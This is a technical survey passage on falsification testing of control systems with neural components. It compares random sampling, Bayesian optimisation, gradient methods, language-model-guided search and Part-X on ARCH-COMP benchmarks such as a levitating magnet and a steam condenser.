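| Lander, diffusion | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.876 |
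| Lander, adaptive stress testing | 0.912 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| F-16, diffusion | 0.687 | 0.886 | 0.981 |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 0.410 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced a failure in 91% of its samples, but those failures represented only 3% of the true ones. An engineer who compared methods by counting failures would have preferred adaptive stress testing, but would have seen many nearly identical failures.

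The weakness of this measure is that the true sample takes so much computation to produce. For the lander, Monte Carlo needed two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem when it extended the method from a fixed starting state to any starting arrangement of two vehicles at a crossroads. In the scenario where both vehicles arrive by the same road, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses the same three scores to judge failure samplers that help a vehicle plan around collisions. All these studies use coverage of the failure distribution to evaluate a method on problems that brute force can solve, whereas an engineer with a new system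 has no true sample to compare against.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial lorry's planning software in a simulated merge by adding noise to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 runs, so there was no true distribution of failures to compare against. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but its failures tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These were far more likely under the noise model, and the researchers judged them more varied, but nine failures are too few to establish how many kinds exist.

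Another option is to measure how far apart the failures lie, which requires no true sample. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the average squared distance between pairs of failures. Its method combines a small number of tests on the real target with a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator. It selects scenarios far from earlier tests or between known clusters, then keeps those likely to cause failures, according to a corrected prediction from the stand-in.

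They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using a task in which a camera system detects vehicles in real driving scenes. The full method scored 0.78 for coverage, and 24% of its tests were failures. Choosing scenarios for novelty alone raised coverage to 0.91 but cut the failures to 11%. Removing both the novelty term and the step that spreads out each batch raised the failures to 32% and lowered coverage to 0.48.

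Average pairwise distance can still be misleading. Four failures on the unit interval, two at 0 and two at 1, have an average squared distance of 0.67. Four evenly spaced failures, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, represent the interval better but have an average of only 0.37. The result also depends on how the engineer describes a scenario. Parashar and colleagues encode each scene in one of their driving tasks as 384 numbers, and acknowledge that performance may depend on whether distances between such descriptions reflect real differences in behaviour.

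## A levitating magnet with a neural controller: search guided by robustness

A magnet floats above a coil, and a neural controller sets the coil's current so that the magnet's position, Pos, follows a reference, Ref. The reference can change during the run and take any value between 1 and 3. The model comes from an example by MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify hybrid systems, uses it as a benchmark. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) note in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that the model has no mode switches, so abrupt changes enter only through jumps in the reference. The model is convenient for comparing search methods because it has one input, one output and a 40-second simulation.

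The controller uses the NARMA-L2 design. It predicts the next position as $f + g\,u$, where $u$ is the new current and trained networks compute $f$ and $g$ from recent positions and currents. It then sets the current so that the prediction equals the reference, $u = (\mathrm{Ref} - f)/g$. Errors in the networks' model of the magnet therefore cause errors in the current.

### The settling requirement

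The main requirement, which the competition labels NN, is that the magnet settles soon after the reference changes:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\Big(|\mathrm{Pos}-\mathrm{Ref}| > 0.005+\beta|\mathrm{Ref}| \ \rightarrow\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\ |\mathrm{Pos}-\mathrm{Ref}| < 0.005+\beta|\mathrm{Ref}|\Big).$$

If the position error exceeds a tolerance at any moment between 1 and 37 seconds, a full second in which the error stays below the tolerance must begin within the next two seconds. The outer window ends at 37 seconds because the rest of the formula depends on the error up to three seconds later.

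The allowed error grows with the reference, so the requirement is strictest at low references. NN uses $\beta = 0.03$, which allows an error of 0.035 at Ref = 1 and 0.005 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.065 at Ref = 2. A looser version with $\beta = 0.04$ allows 0.045 and 0.085.

To see how the robustness works, let $e(t)$ be the error minus the tolerance. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the robustness is

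$$\rho = \inf_{t\in[1,37]}\ \max\Big\{-e(t),\ \sup_{t'\in[t,t+2]}\ \inf_{t''\in[t',t'+1]} -e(t'')\Big\}.$$

Suppose the magnet wobbles around a reference of 2 and its error peaks at 0.07 twice a second. Every one-second period contains a peak, so with $\beta = 0.03$ the robustness is 0.065 − 0.07 = −0.005 and the requirement fails. With $\beta = 0.04$ the robustness is +0.015. Raising $\beta$ by 0.01 widens the tolerance by 0.01 × Ref, which adds between 0.01 and 0.03 to the robustness of any trajectory. Every input that violates the looser requirement therefore also violates NN, but some inputs violate only NN.

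The formula needs a limit on how often the reference may jump. If the reference made large jumps more than once a second, every controller would fail, because the magnet's position cannot jump with it. One of the competition's input formats requires at least three seconds between jumps, which leaves two seconds for settling and one for staying settled. Kötz and colleagues let their tool vary the reference freely within its range, and the counterexamples it found change the reference too rapidly for the magnet to settle. Such a counterexample may show only that the requirement lacks a condition on its input, and an engineer would have to check this before concluding that the network is at fault.

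A separate requirement, NNx, covers the first three seconds with the reference between 1.95 and 2.05. It has three parts:

- The magnet rises above 3.2 at some time in the first second.
- It then stays between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second, starting between 1 and 1.5 seconds.
- It stays between 1.825 and 2.175 from 2 to 3 seconds.

Breaking any one part breaks NNx. The search has little room, because the reference can move by only 0.05 either side of 2.

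### The competition's rules

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses how to build the reference signal, as long as jumps are at least three seconds apart. In the fixed format, the reference has exactly three constant segments. If these are equally long, each lasts about 13.3 seconds, and a candidate test is a point $(r_1, r_2, r_3)$ in the box $[1,3]^3$. The search then has three dimensions, compared with ten for the automatic transmission.

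Each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, because most of the algorithms involve chance, and each attempt may use up to 1,500 simulations. Teams run the tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. The organisers then check that each input lies in the allowed range, that it breaks the requirement, and that the reported robustness is consistent with that result. The report gives the number of successful attempts and the mean and median number of simulations per successful attempt. A tool that fails often can therefore still have a low mean.

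The checking software did not confirm ATheNA's and ARIsTEO's results on the magnet benchmark. The same thing had happened a year earlier. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, inspected that year's test cases by hand, found them correct and blamed an undiagnosed fault in the software.

### Choosing the next reference signal

Uniform random sampling draws three numbers between 1 and 3, runs the simulation and stops if the robustness is negative. Otherwise it draws three new numbers without using earlier results. If a share $p$ of the box violates the requirement, this takes $1/p$ simulations on average. Random sampling is the natural baseline because a guided search is worth its extra complexity only if it needs fewer simulations.

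Simulated annealing instead takes a random walk through the box. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* describes such a walk guided by robustness. At each step, the algorithm tries a point near the current one. It always moves there if the robustness falls, and if the robustness rises by $\Delta$, it moves with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ shrinks during the run. With $\tau = 0.02$, the walk accepts a step that raises the robustness by 0.02 about 37% of the time, so it can climb out of a shallow local minimum. With $\tau = 0.005$, it accepts the same step less than 2% of the time.

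The falsification tool S-TaLiRo offers simulated annealing, but the competition's entry of this type is ATheNA, which extends S-TaLiRo with a score hand-written by an engineer. ATheNA minimises a weighted average of the robustness and this score. For NN, the score rewards a low reference at 20 seconds and carries 80% of the weight. In the fixed format, this pushes the middle segment down towards the references with the tightest tolerance. The team devised these scores by reverse-engineering each model, so ATheNA's results depend partly on human insight into the system.

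ForeSee combines an outer Monte Carlo tree search over the formula with an inner search by CMA-ES, the local search that Adimoolam and colleagues used in their combined algorithm. NN has the form "always (the error is within tolerance, or the magnet settles)", and a counterexample must make both halves fail at the same moment. ForeSee can treat one half as a yes-or-no condition and minimise the numerical robustness of the other, so it never has to compare the robustness values of the two halves. The tree search decides which part of the formula to minimise. It tries each choice with a short run of CMA-ES, then spends more effort on the choices that have gone well while occasionally returning to those it has tried less.

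Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the robustness. The model uses nearby tests to predict the robustness at any untested $(r_1, r_2, r_3)$ and to estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm then simulates a point where the prediction is low, the uncertainty is high, or both, and updates the model with the result. The competition's version, ConBO-LS, simulates 100 sampled points before it uses the model to guide the search. It searches for violations of all of a benchmark's requirements together, with a shared budget of 1,500 simulations.

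GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose the next inputs. Each prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the robustness of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight candidates. The program discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tested, and simulates the rest, which are the only ones that count towards the budget. For each candidate, the model also lists the earlier tests it builds on and gives a short reason, so that an engineer can check afterwards whether the search was exploring new regions or refining old ones.

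LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a similar loop but generates one candidate at a time. Its prompt includes only the ten most recent tests, in the order they were run.

### Results on the magnet

The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded in ARCH-COMP 2026, with the mean number of simulations in the successful attempts in brackets. A dash means no result. The table includes ARIsTEO, which searches a learned surrogate of the system, for comparison.

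| Method | NN, free | NN, fixed | β = 0.04, free | β = 0.04, fixed | NNx, free | NNx, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | – | – | – | 8 (457.1) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) | 0 | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) | 0 | 0 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) | – | – |
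| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) | 0 | 10 (141.5) |

On NN in the free format, random sampling needed fewer simulations than every guided method that succeeded in all ten attempts. This does not prove that guidance is harmful, because the teams chose their own input signals. If about one random input in 39 causes a violation, 100 random inputs have a 93% chance of including at least one that does. ConBO-LS starts with 100 sampled points, yet half of its attempts needed more than 230 simulations. Violations were therefore probably rarer among its input signals than among those of the random baseline, so the comparison reflects the choice of signal as well as the choice of search.

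The fixed format gives a fairer comparison. Random sampling took 277 simulations on average, so roughly 0.36% of the box violates NN, which is the volume of a cube with sides of about 0.3. All the guided methods had lower averages. Each average comes from only ten attempts, though, so the true figure for random sampling could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 580. ATheNA (53) and ConBO-LS (76) are clearly better than random sampling, but the advantage of ForeSee, GLLMPro and ARIsTEO could be due to chance.

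Even the two clear improvements need qualification. ATheNA used its engineers' hint, and had a much worse result with the same hint in the free format. ConBO-LS took a median of 83 simulations, so at least five of its ten successes came from its initial sample of 100 points, before the statistical model had chosen any.

The tools differ more on the looser requirement, $\beta = 0.04$. In the fixed format, GLLMPro succeeded in every attempt and needed only slightly more simulations than on NN, while no other entrant succeeded more than five times. If ForeSee's five failed attempts each used the full budget, it ran about 2,300 simulations per counterexample, compared with 170 for GLLMPro. This requirement has no random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much guidance helped any of the methods. If the organisers still have the random trajectories from NN, they could produce a baseline without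 new simulations by recomputing each trajectory's robustness with the wider tolerance.

The published averages leave out failed attempts, which makes a large difference for NNx. Random sampling succeeded in eight of ten attempts, with a mean of 457 simulations. If the two failures are counted at 1,500 simulations each, it found one violation per 832 simulations. ATheNA, ConBO-LS and ARIsTEO did better, succeeding in all ten attempts with means between 141 and 228. ForeSee failed every time in both formats. FReaK, another surrogate-based tool, did not enter in 2026, but a year earlier Khandait and colleagues recorded that it succeeded in all ten attempts on each of the three requirements in both formats.

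### A language model as the search algorithm

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements from five of the competition's benchmarks, in the free format, using the model GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort. They compared it with the best 2025 entrants, ranking tools by number of successful attempts and then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten attempts. A numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation, so it could do this only if most inputs broke the requirement or if it happened to start from one that did.

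GLLMPro shows the same ability on the speed limit for the automatic transmission, where it too needed one simulation in every attempt. Random sampling never broke that requirement in ten attempts, and ConBO-LS did so in five, after more than 1,100 simulations on average. A model that reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can conclude by simple reasoning that full throttle and no braking will give the highest speed.

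To see which information mattered, the researchers tried four prompts of increasing detail with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano:

1. The ranges of the inputs, numbered but without names, and the robustness of earlier tests.
2. The same, plus the requirement and the names of the signals.
3. The same, plus samples of the output signals from earlier tests.
4. The same, plus the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness of each earlier test.

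The critical time for the speed limit is the moment of highest speed. For a nested formula such as NN, the program works inwards until it reaches the innermost condition. It goes to the time with the lowest robustness at each "always" and the time with the highest robustness at each "eventually".

| Requirement | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, speed limit (AT1) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
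| Transmission, speed limit at low engine revolutions (AT6b) | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Five cars in a line (CC5) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| Magnet, NN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet, NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

Names were enough for the simple speed limit. For AT6b, which needs a car that goes fast while its engine turns slowly, the output signals made the larger difference. On CC5, a nested requirement on the gaps between cars, the smaller model did best with the prompt that contained the least information.

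On the magnet, the full LLM-Falsifier system with GPT-5 mini broke NN in one attempt out of ten, after 97 simulations, and never broke the version with $\beta = 0.04$. The researchers stopped each attempt at 100 simulations instead of 1,500 to save money. The random baseline would probably have broken NN in about nine attempts out of ten within that limit. But LLM-Falsifier used the same type of input signal as ConBO-LS, which needed 367 simulations on average, so its low success rate is weaker evidence against it than it seems. GLLMPro's median on NN was 113 simulations, so the same limit would also have cut off more than half of its successes.

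The NNx result is odd because the language models broke this requirement with their first simulation in every attempt, even when the prompt included neither the signal names nor the formula, while four competition tools had failed on it in the same free format. Knowledge of magnets cannot be the reason if the prompt never mentions one. The models might have tried a simple input that random sampling would almost never draw, such as a reference held at one end of its range, but the experiments by Kötz and colleagues count against this. Their tool begins each run with a reference that stays at one end of the range for five seconds, longer than NNx lasts, yet it succeeded in only six of ten runs and needed 4.8 simulations on average. The studies may instead have set up NNx differently. The competition's organisers could find out by putting one of LLM-Falsifier's inputs through their own checks.

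Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also list random sampling as failing on NNx and on $\beta = 0.04$. According to the 2025 report, nobody had run random sampling on either of these in the free format, or on the F-16 and steam condenser benchmarks, so the zeros represent missing data.

The method needs few simulations, but it can still be slow and expensive. On the transmission, one round with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds on average, so an attempt that used all 100 simulations would take more than two hours. The researchers say that the model cost considerably more to run than classical search methods, and they recommend their approach mainly where each simulation is expensive. They also caution that their examples of reasoning come from a different, open-source model, because OpenAI does not release GPT-5 mini's full reasoning.

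### Would the advantage carry over to a new system?

The signal names clearly help, which is not in itself a flaw, because engineers usually give signals descriptive names and a new system would often offer similar clues. The names should help less when they do not reveal a signal's effect. For example, "Ref" and "Pos" suggest that large jumps will be hard to follow, but not which jumps leave an error of 0.07 where 0.065 is allowed. If a sensor labelled "speed" reported something else, a model that relied on the label would concentrate its search in the wrong place.

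Some of the quick successes don't depend on names. With the barest prompt, GPT-5 nano broke a limit on engine revolutions in an average of 1.5 simulations, compared with 7.6 for random sampling. It broke one of the requirements on the line of cars in 2.6, compared with 15.4. One likely reason is that language models tend to propose simple inputs, with values at the ends of their ranges. This would fit an observation in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) that simple, coarse signals either break typical benchmark requirements at once or need only small changes to do so. Trying extreme values would also work on a new system if its failures lie at the extremes. A few hundred simulations with each input value set randomly to its minimum or maximum would test whether they do, without a language model.

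Memorisation is harder to rule out. The competition has run a falsification category since 2017, and its models and validation results are in a public repository. A language model may have seen the formulas, discussions of them, and even inputs that violate them. Removing the names does not fully hide a benchmark, since a brake that ranges from 0 to 325 is distinctive. But GPT-5 nano needed 25 simulations for the speed limit without names, and the larger model failed on NN and on two gear-change requirements that are just as public. A model simply recalling published answers should have done better.

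Neither study includes an experiment that separates reasoning from recall. Such an experiment could give the signals neutral names, swap the names of throttle and brake, or use systems built after the model's training data was collected. The competition's synthetic benchmarks, introduced in 2025, would be suitable because their outputs are called $b$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, but they exist only in the fixed format, which LLM-Falsifier's evaluation left out. Until someone runs such a test, LLM-Falsifier's 14 first places are good evidence of how it performs on familiar, well-labelled models, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a newly designed controller.

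### What a robustness score leaves out

Most of these methods try to minimise robustness, which on the magnet reflects only the worst moment of the run. With three segments, the magnet may have to settle up to three times. If the jump from $r_1$ to $r_2$ currently gives the lowest robustness, small changes to $r_3$ have no effect on the score, even if a slightly different $r_3$ would bring the magnet close to failure. A search can therefore keep refining one jump until it reaches a local minimum just above zero, while a different jump would break the requirement. ForeSee's results with $\beta = 0.04$ are consistent with this, since five attempts succeeded after about 800 simulations and five never did, but the published figures are not detailed enough to confirm it.

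The score is even less useful for guiding the search when it can take only a few values. Four of the transmission requirements concern which gear is engaged, and because gears are whole numbers, the robustness stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, over large regions of the input space. In those regions, the search has no indication of which direction to take. LLM-Falsifier failed in all ten attempts on two of the four requirements, but it found violations of the other two in every attempt, after fewer than three simulations on average.

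The magnet's requirements involve only positions, so differences of scale do not arise. This may be why ForeSee, which is mainly designed to avoid comparing quantities on different scales, has no obvious advantage there. The problem does arise with the transmission. Under one of its requirements, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. Suppose a test reaches 3,400 revolutions per minute and a speed of 30. The robustness is the larger of 3,400 − 3,000 = 400 and 35 − 30 = 5, so only the engine's revolutions affect it. The search will reduce them until they fall below 3,000, probably by easing off the throttle, which also slows the car and moves it away from the violation.

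Khandait and colleagues report results for three requirements of this form in the free format. Random sampling took 74, 251 and 185 simulations on average. ConBO-LS took 187, 545 and 249, with one failed attempt on the second requirement. ForeSee took 108, 252 and 149, which is fewer than ConBO-LS on all three requirements but fewer than random sampling only on the last.

The search also does not record which regions it has left unexplored. ConBO-LS failed to break the $\beta = 0.04$ requirement in all ten attempts in the fixed format, although GLLMPro found a counterexample in the same three-dimensional box in all ten of its own. An engineer who had only ConBO-LS's success count and number of simulations would have had no sign that a counterexample existed, and might have concluded that the controller was safe.

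The input space is small enough that measuring coverage would have been practical. Dividing the box into cells with sides of 0.2 gives 1,000 cells, so a budget of 1,500 simulations could visit every one. With sides of 0.1 there are 8,000 cells, and the same budget could reach at most 19% of them, while the inputs that violate NN would fill only about 29 cells. Entrants in the competition are not asked to report coverage, and only one, Part-X, estimates how much of the input space could still contain violations.

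## A steam condenser with a recurrent network: what a failed search shows

In the 2026 competition, no method with a reported result for the steam condenser found an input that violates the condenser's requirement, although earlier searches had found such inputs. An unsuccessful search therefore proves little about whether a violation exists. The benchmark can also be used to test Part-X, which estimates how much of the input space could still lead to a violation.

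A condenser cools steam until it turns back into water. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) used a condenser model with five continuous variables and trained a recurrent neural network to imitate a conventional controller. A recurrent network carries information from each time step to the next, in this case six numbers, so its output depends on earlier readings as well as the current one.

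The only input is the steam flow rate, which can vary between 3.99 and 4.01. A run lasts 35 seconds, and the pressure $p$ must stay within a narrow band for the last five:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[30,35]}\,(87 \le p \le 87.5).$$

The robustness is the smallest distance between the pressure and the nearer limit during those five seconds, so it cannot exceed 0.25. A steady flow of 4.00 gives 0.206, while 3.99 gives 0.241 and 4.01 gives 0.171. Holding the flow at either extreme therefore does not come close to a violation, and finding one requires a flow that varies over time.

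### Following the gradient through the plant and the network

The robustness depends on one critical time $t_*$, when the pressure comes closest to a limit. Yaghoubi and Fainekos replace it with half the squared distance between the state at that time, $x(t_*)$, and a target $r_*$ on the limit:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x(t_*) - r_*\|^2.$$

The target leaves the network's six memory values as they are, because the requirement does not restrict them.

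To reduce $J$, the search needs to know how a small change in flow at each earlier moment would affect the pressure at $t_*$. That effect passes through the plant and the network many times. The method tracks it with a co-state $\lambda(t)$, which measures how sensitive $J$ is to a small change in the state at time $t$. It starts at the critical time and works backwards:

$$\lambda(t_*) = x(t_*) - r_*, \qquad \dot\lambda = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \delta w(t) = -B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t).$$

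Here $\delta w(t)$ is the suggested change in flow. The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from a linear approximation of the closed loop around the simulated trajectory, $\dot x \approx Ax + Bw$. Since $A$ covers both the network and the plant, the calculation includes pressure changes that alter the network's memory and later affect the pressure again.

Suppose a plant has one variable, $\dot x = -0.5x + w$, and its state at the critical time is 0.2 below an upper limit. Then $\lambda(t_*) = -0.2$, and the suggested increase in the input is 0.2 at that moment, 0.074 two seconds earlier and 0.027 four seconds earlier. The earlier increases are smaller because an input's effect on this plant's state decays over time.

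The algorithm multiplies the suggested changes by a step size, clips the new signal to the allowed range and simulates again. If the robustness falls, it keeps the signal and increases the step size. Otherwise it decreases the step size and tries again. One backward pass gives a suggested change for every instant, so the engineer does not have to reduce the signal to a few control points.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos call the method gray-box because it needs the linear approximations, which Simulink can supply, but not the plant's equations or the network's weights. It also needs smooth activation functions, so ReLU networks would require an extension.

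### From a near miss to a violation

The gradient search alone did not find a violation of the requirement. Starting from the three steady flows, it lowered the robustness to between 0.0002 and 0.0003 and stopped there. One likely reason is that $\lambda(t_*)$ is the remaining distance to the target, so the suggested changes shrink towards zero as the pressure approaches the limit, and nothing in $J$ rewards exceeding the limit.

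Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined the gradient search with a global search, either random sampling or simulated annealing. They switched to the gradient search after 50 consecutive samples without improvement for random sampling, and after 30 for simulated annealing. They ran each method 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run.

| Search | Runs that found a violation | Average lowest robustness | Average simulations | Average time |
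|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with gradient | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing with gradient | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 s |

Using the gradient roughly doubled the time per simulation, but the search needed far fewer simulations. The violations are very small, since the pressure leaves a band 0.5 wide by less than 0.002 on average. A different numerical solver might remove some of them.

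The experiment does not separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the signals, because the gradient search can also produce flows that change faster than those from a sampler with a few parameters. Results from earlier competitions help to separate them. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) lists 50 attempts per tool, with at most 300 simulations each. The tool zlscheck, which also follows gradients, succeeded in all 50 attempts when the flow could change every 0.2 seconds. It failed in all 50 in the fixed format, with 20 segments of 1.75 seconds each. Fast changes alone were not enough either, since a reinforcement learning tool that could change the flow every 0.1 seconds never succeeded.

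The right family of signals can also make a gradient unnecessary. Breach, another falsification tool, failed in all 50 attempts in 2020 with steps of 1.75 seconds. A year later its team switched to pulses with an adjustable period and delay, and it succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*). This agrees with Ramezani and colleagues' finding that pulses break many requirements with very few parameters. The report lists the pulses under the fixed format, although a pulse with an adjustable period need not switch at the segment boundaries.

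ARIsTEO's 2020 result is doubtful. It broke the requirement with a single simulation in every attempt, in both formats, but the organisers did not check submitted inputs independently until 2021. ARIsTEO had no successes in the 2026 results of Khandait and colleagues, even with 1,500 simulations per attempt.

### How Part-X estimates the share of inputs that fail

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, set out to give an engineer something to conclude when a search finds nothing. Their algorithm divides the input box into regions that probably pass, regions that probably fail and regions that remain undecided. With the 2026 competition settings, it works as follows:

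1. Simulate 20 inputs spread over the box and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness. This is the kind of statistical model that Bayesian optimisation uses, with a prediction $\hat y(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ for each input $x$, and one smoothness parameter per dimension.
2. Add 20 simulations by Bayesian optimisation, then refit the model.
3. Estimate the lowest value of $\hat y - 1.96s$ and the highest value of $\hat y + 1.96s$ in the region, using 20 batches of 500 random points. These points need only the statistical model, so they cost no simulations.
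4. Classify the region as satisfying if the lowest value is above zero, and as violating if the highest is below zero. Otherwise, cut it in half along a randomly chosen axis and repeat the process in each half with a separate model.
5. Keep sampling the classified regions, mainly where the model gives violations a higher probability. If the new results contradict a label, return the region to the undecided group.
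6. Stop after 2,000 simulations, or when every region has a label or is too small to cut.

For example, if the most doubtful point in a region has a predicted robustness of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the lower value is 0.041 and the region counts as satisfying. If the prediction is 0.04 with the same standard deviation, the lower value is −0.019, so Part-X splits the region.

The estimated failing volume is the share of the box where the models predict violations, at a chosen level of confidence. Separate models help when the robustness jumps at a mode switch, because a cut can put the two sides of the jump in different regions. Pedrielli and colleagues also prove bounds on the misclassified volume. Their proof assumes that the robustness is smooth within each region and that the smoothness parameters are known. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from a few dozen simulations.

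Part-X works well when the input has only a few dimensions. Pedrielli and colleagues applied it to an F-16 ground collision avoidance system whose three inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. From an initial altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of inputs lead to a crash, and 250,000 random simulations gave 0.0679%. From 2,338.4 feet, the same number of random simulations found no crash, while Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs.

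More dimensions make the task much harder. Each new region needs about 20 further simulations, so a budget of 2,000 simulations allows roughly 100 regions. The condenser's fixed format has 20 dimensions, and halving each axis once would create more than a million regions.

### Checking the bounds against other searches

Khandait and colleagues publish 95% bounds from Part-X for most of the competition's requirements, but do not analyse them in depth. These bounds can be checked against the other tools' results. In the table, the condenser, the magnet and the F-16 are the same as before. CC4 and CCx concern the gaps between five cars in a line, and the gear requirement is that a car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it.

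| Requirement | Format | Part-X successes out of 10 | Bounds on failing share | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser | free | 0 | 0 to 0 | violations found in earlier years |
| Condenser | fixed | 0 | 0 to 0.000027 | no violations found in 2026 |
| Magnet, NN | free | 10 | 0.48 to 0.88 | random sampling: about 1 in 39, with different signals |
| Magnet, NN | fixed | 10 | 0 to 0.14 | random sampling: about 1 in 277 |
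| F-16 | – | 0 | 0 to 0 | four methods succeeded in all ten attempts |
| CC4 | free and fixed | 0 | 0 to 0 | two tools succeeded in eight of ten attempts |
| CCx | fixed | 10 | 0 to 0 | random sampling: about 1 in 1,400 |
| Second gear | fixed | 10 | 0 to 0 | random sampling: about 1 in 74 |

In the fixed format, the magnet's bounds are wide but contain the estimate from random sampling. In the free format, they are probably too high. If at least 48% of the inputs failed, Part-X should have found a violation in its initial sample after about two simulations, but it took 15 on average.

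The zeros are more serious, because an engineer could mistake them for evidence of safety. The failing shares for CCx and the second-gear requirement cannot be zero, because Part-X itself found a violation of each in every attempt.

How Part-X calculates its bounds helps to explain this. The intervals that Pedrielli and colleagues give for the F-16 match the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation between repeated runs, with negative values set to zero. If the competition entry used the same formula, ten runs that each estimated zero would give an upper bound of exactly zero. Such a bound measures how well the runs agree, but they can all share the same error. On one mathematical test function, the runs estimated the failing area as 17.67 out of 100, with a standard error below 0.0001, but a random sample of 150,000 points, whose own error should be only about 0.1,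 gave 17.03.

Simply counting passes gives a more cautious bound. If $n$ independent random inputs all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of inputs that fail is about $3/n$. This is 0.15% for 2,000 simulations and 0.015% for 20,000. Any tighter bound depends on untested assumptions about the inputs.

### Three ways to get a false zero

CC4 is the clearest example of a tiny failing region. Random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations in the fixed format, which suggests that fewer than 0.02% of inputs fail. Yet CRLFal, a reinforcement learning tool, succeeded in eight attempts after 44 simulations on average, and ForeSee succeeded in eight after 523. The region can be tiny in volume without being narrow, because the input space has 40 dimensions: 20 segments each for the first car's throttle and brake. A region that spans 80% of every axis fills only $0.8^{40}$,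 or 0.013%, of that space. A guided search can reach such a region easily if the score improves as inputs get closer to it.

Part-X uses 10,000 random points to examine each region. If it also uses them to measure the failing volume, a pocket that fills less than a ten-thousandth of the region will often contain none of the points and count as zero. The output may also round small values to zero. The two smallest non-zero upper bounds in the competition's table are $2.70 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.60 \times 10^{-5}$, which is consistent with rounding to six decimal places. Anything below $5 \times 10^{-7}$ would then appear as zero. These effects could explain a zero on CC4 or the condenser, but not on CCx or the second-gear requirement, where the failing shares are about 0.07% and 1.3%.

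The Gaussian process probably makes wrong predictions for the second-gear requirement, because the requirement's robustness, like that of the other gear requirements, is flat over large regions. If every test in a region has the same positive robustness, the fitted variance is zero, and the model predicts with no uncertainty that the whole region passes. CCx is difficult because its box has 40 dimensions, so the model must fit 40 smoothness parameters, initially from 40 simulations.

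A model can also be wrong because it describes the wrong problem, which may have happened with the F-16. Four methods broke its requirement in all ten attempts, after 46 to 389 simulations on average, and Part-X had already performed well on a version of this system. However, the study by Pedrielli and colleagues used pitch and yaw ranges that Ernst and colleagues had identified as a misprint in the 2019 competition report. If Part-X's 2026 entry also used them, it searched different ranges from the other tools. No published account confirms this, but the organisers could settle it by running one of the other tools' counterexamples through Part-X's set-up.

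### What the failed searches on the condenser support

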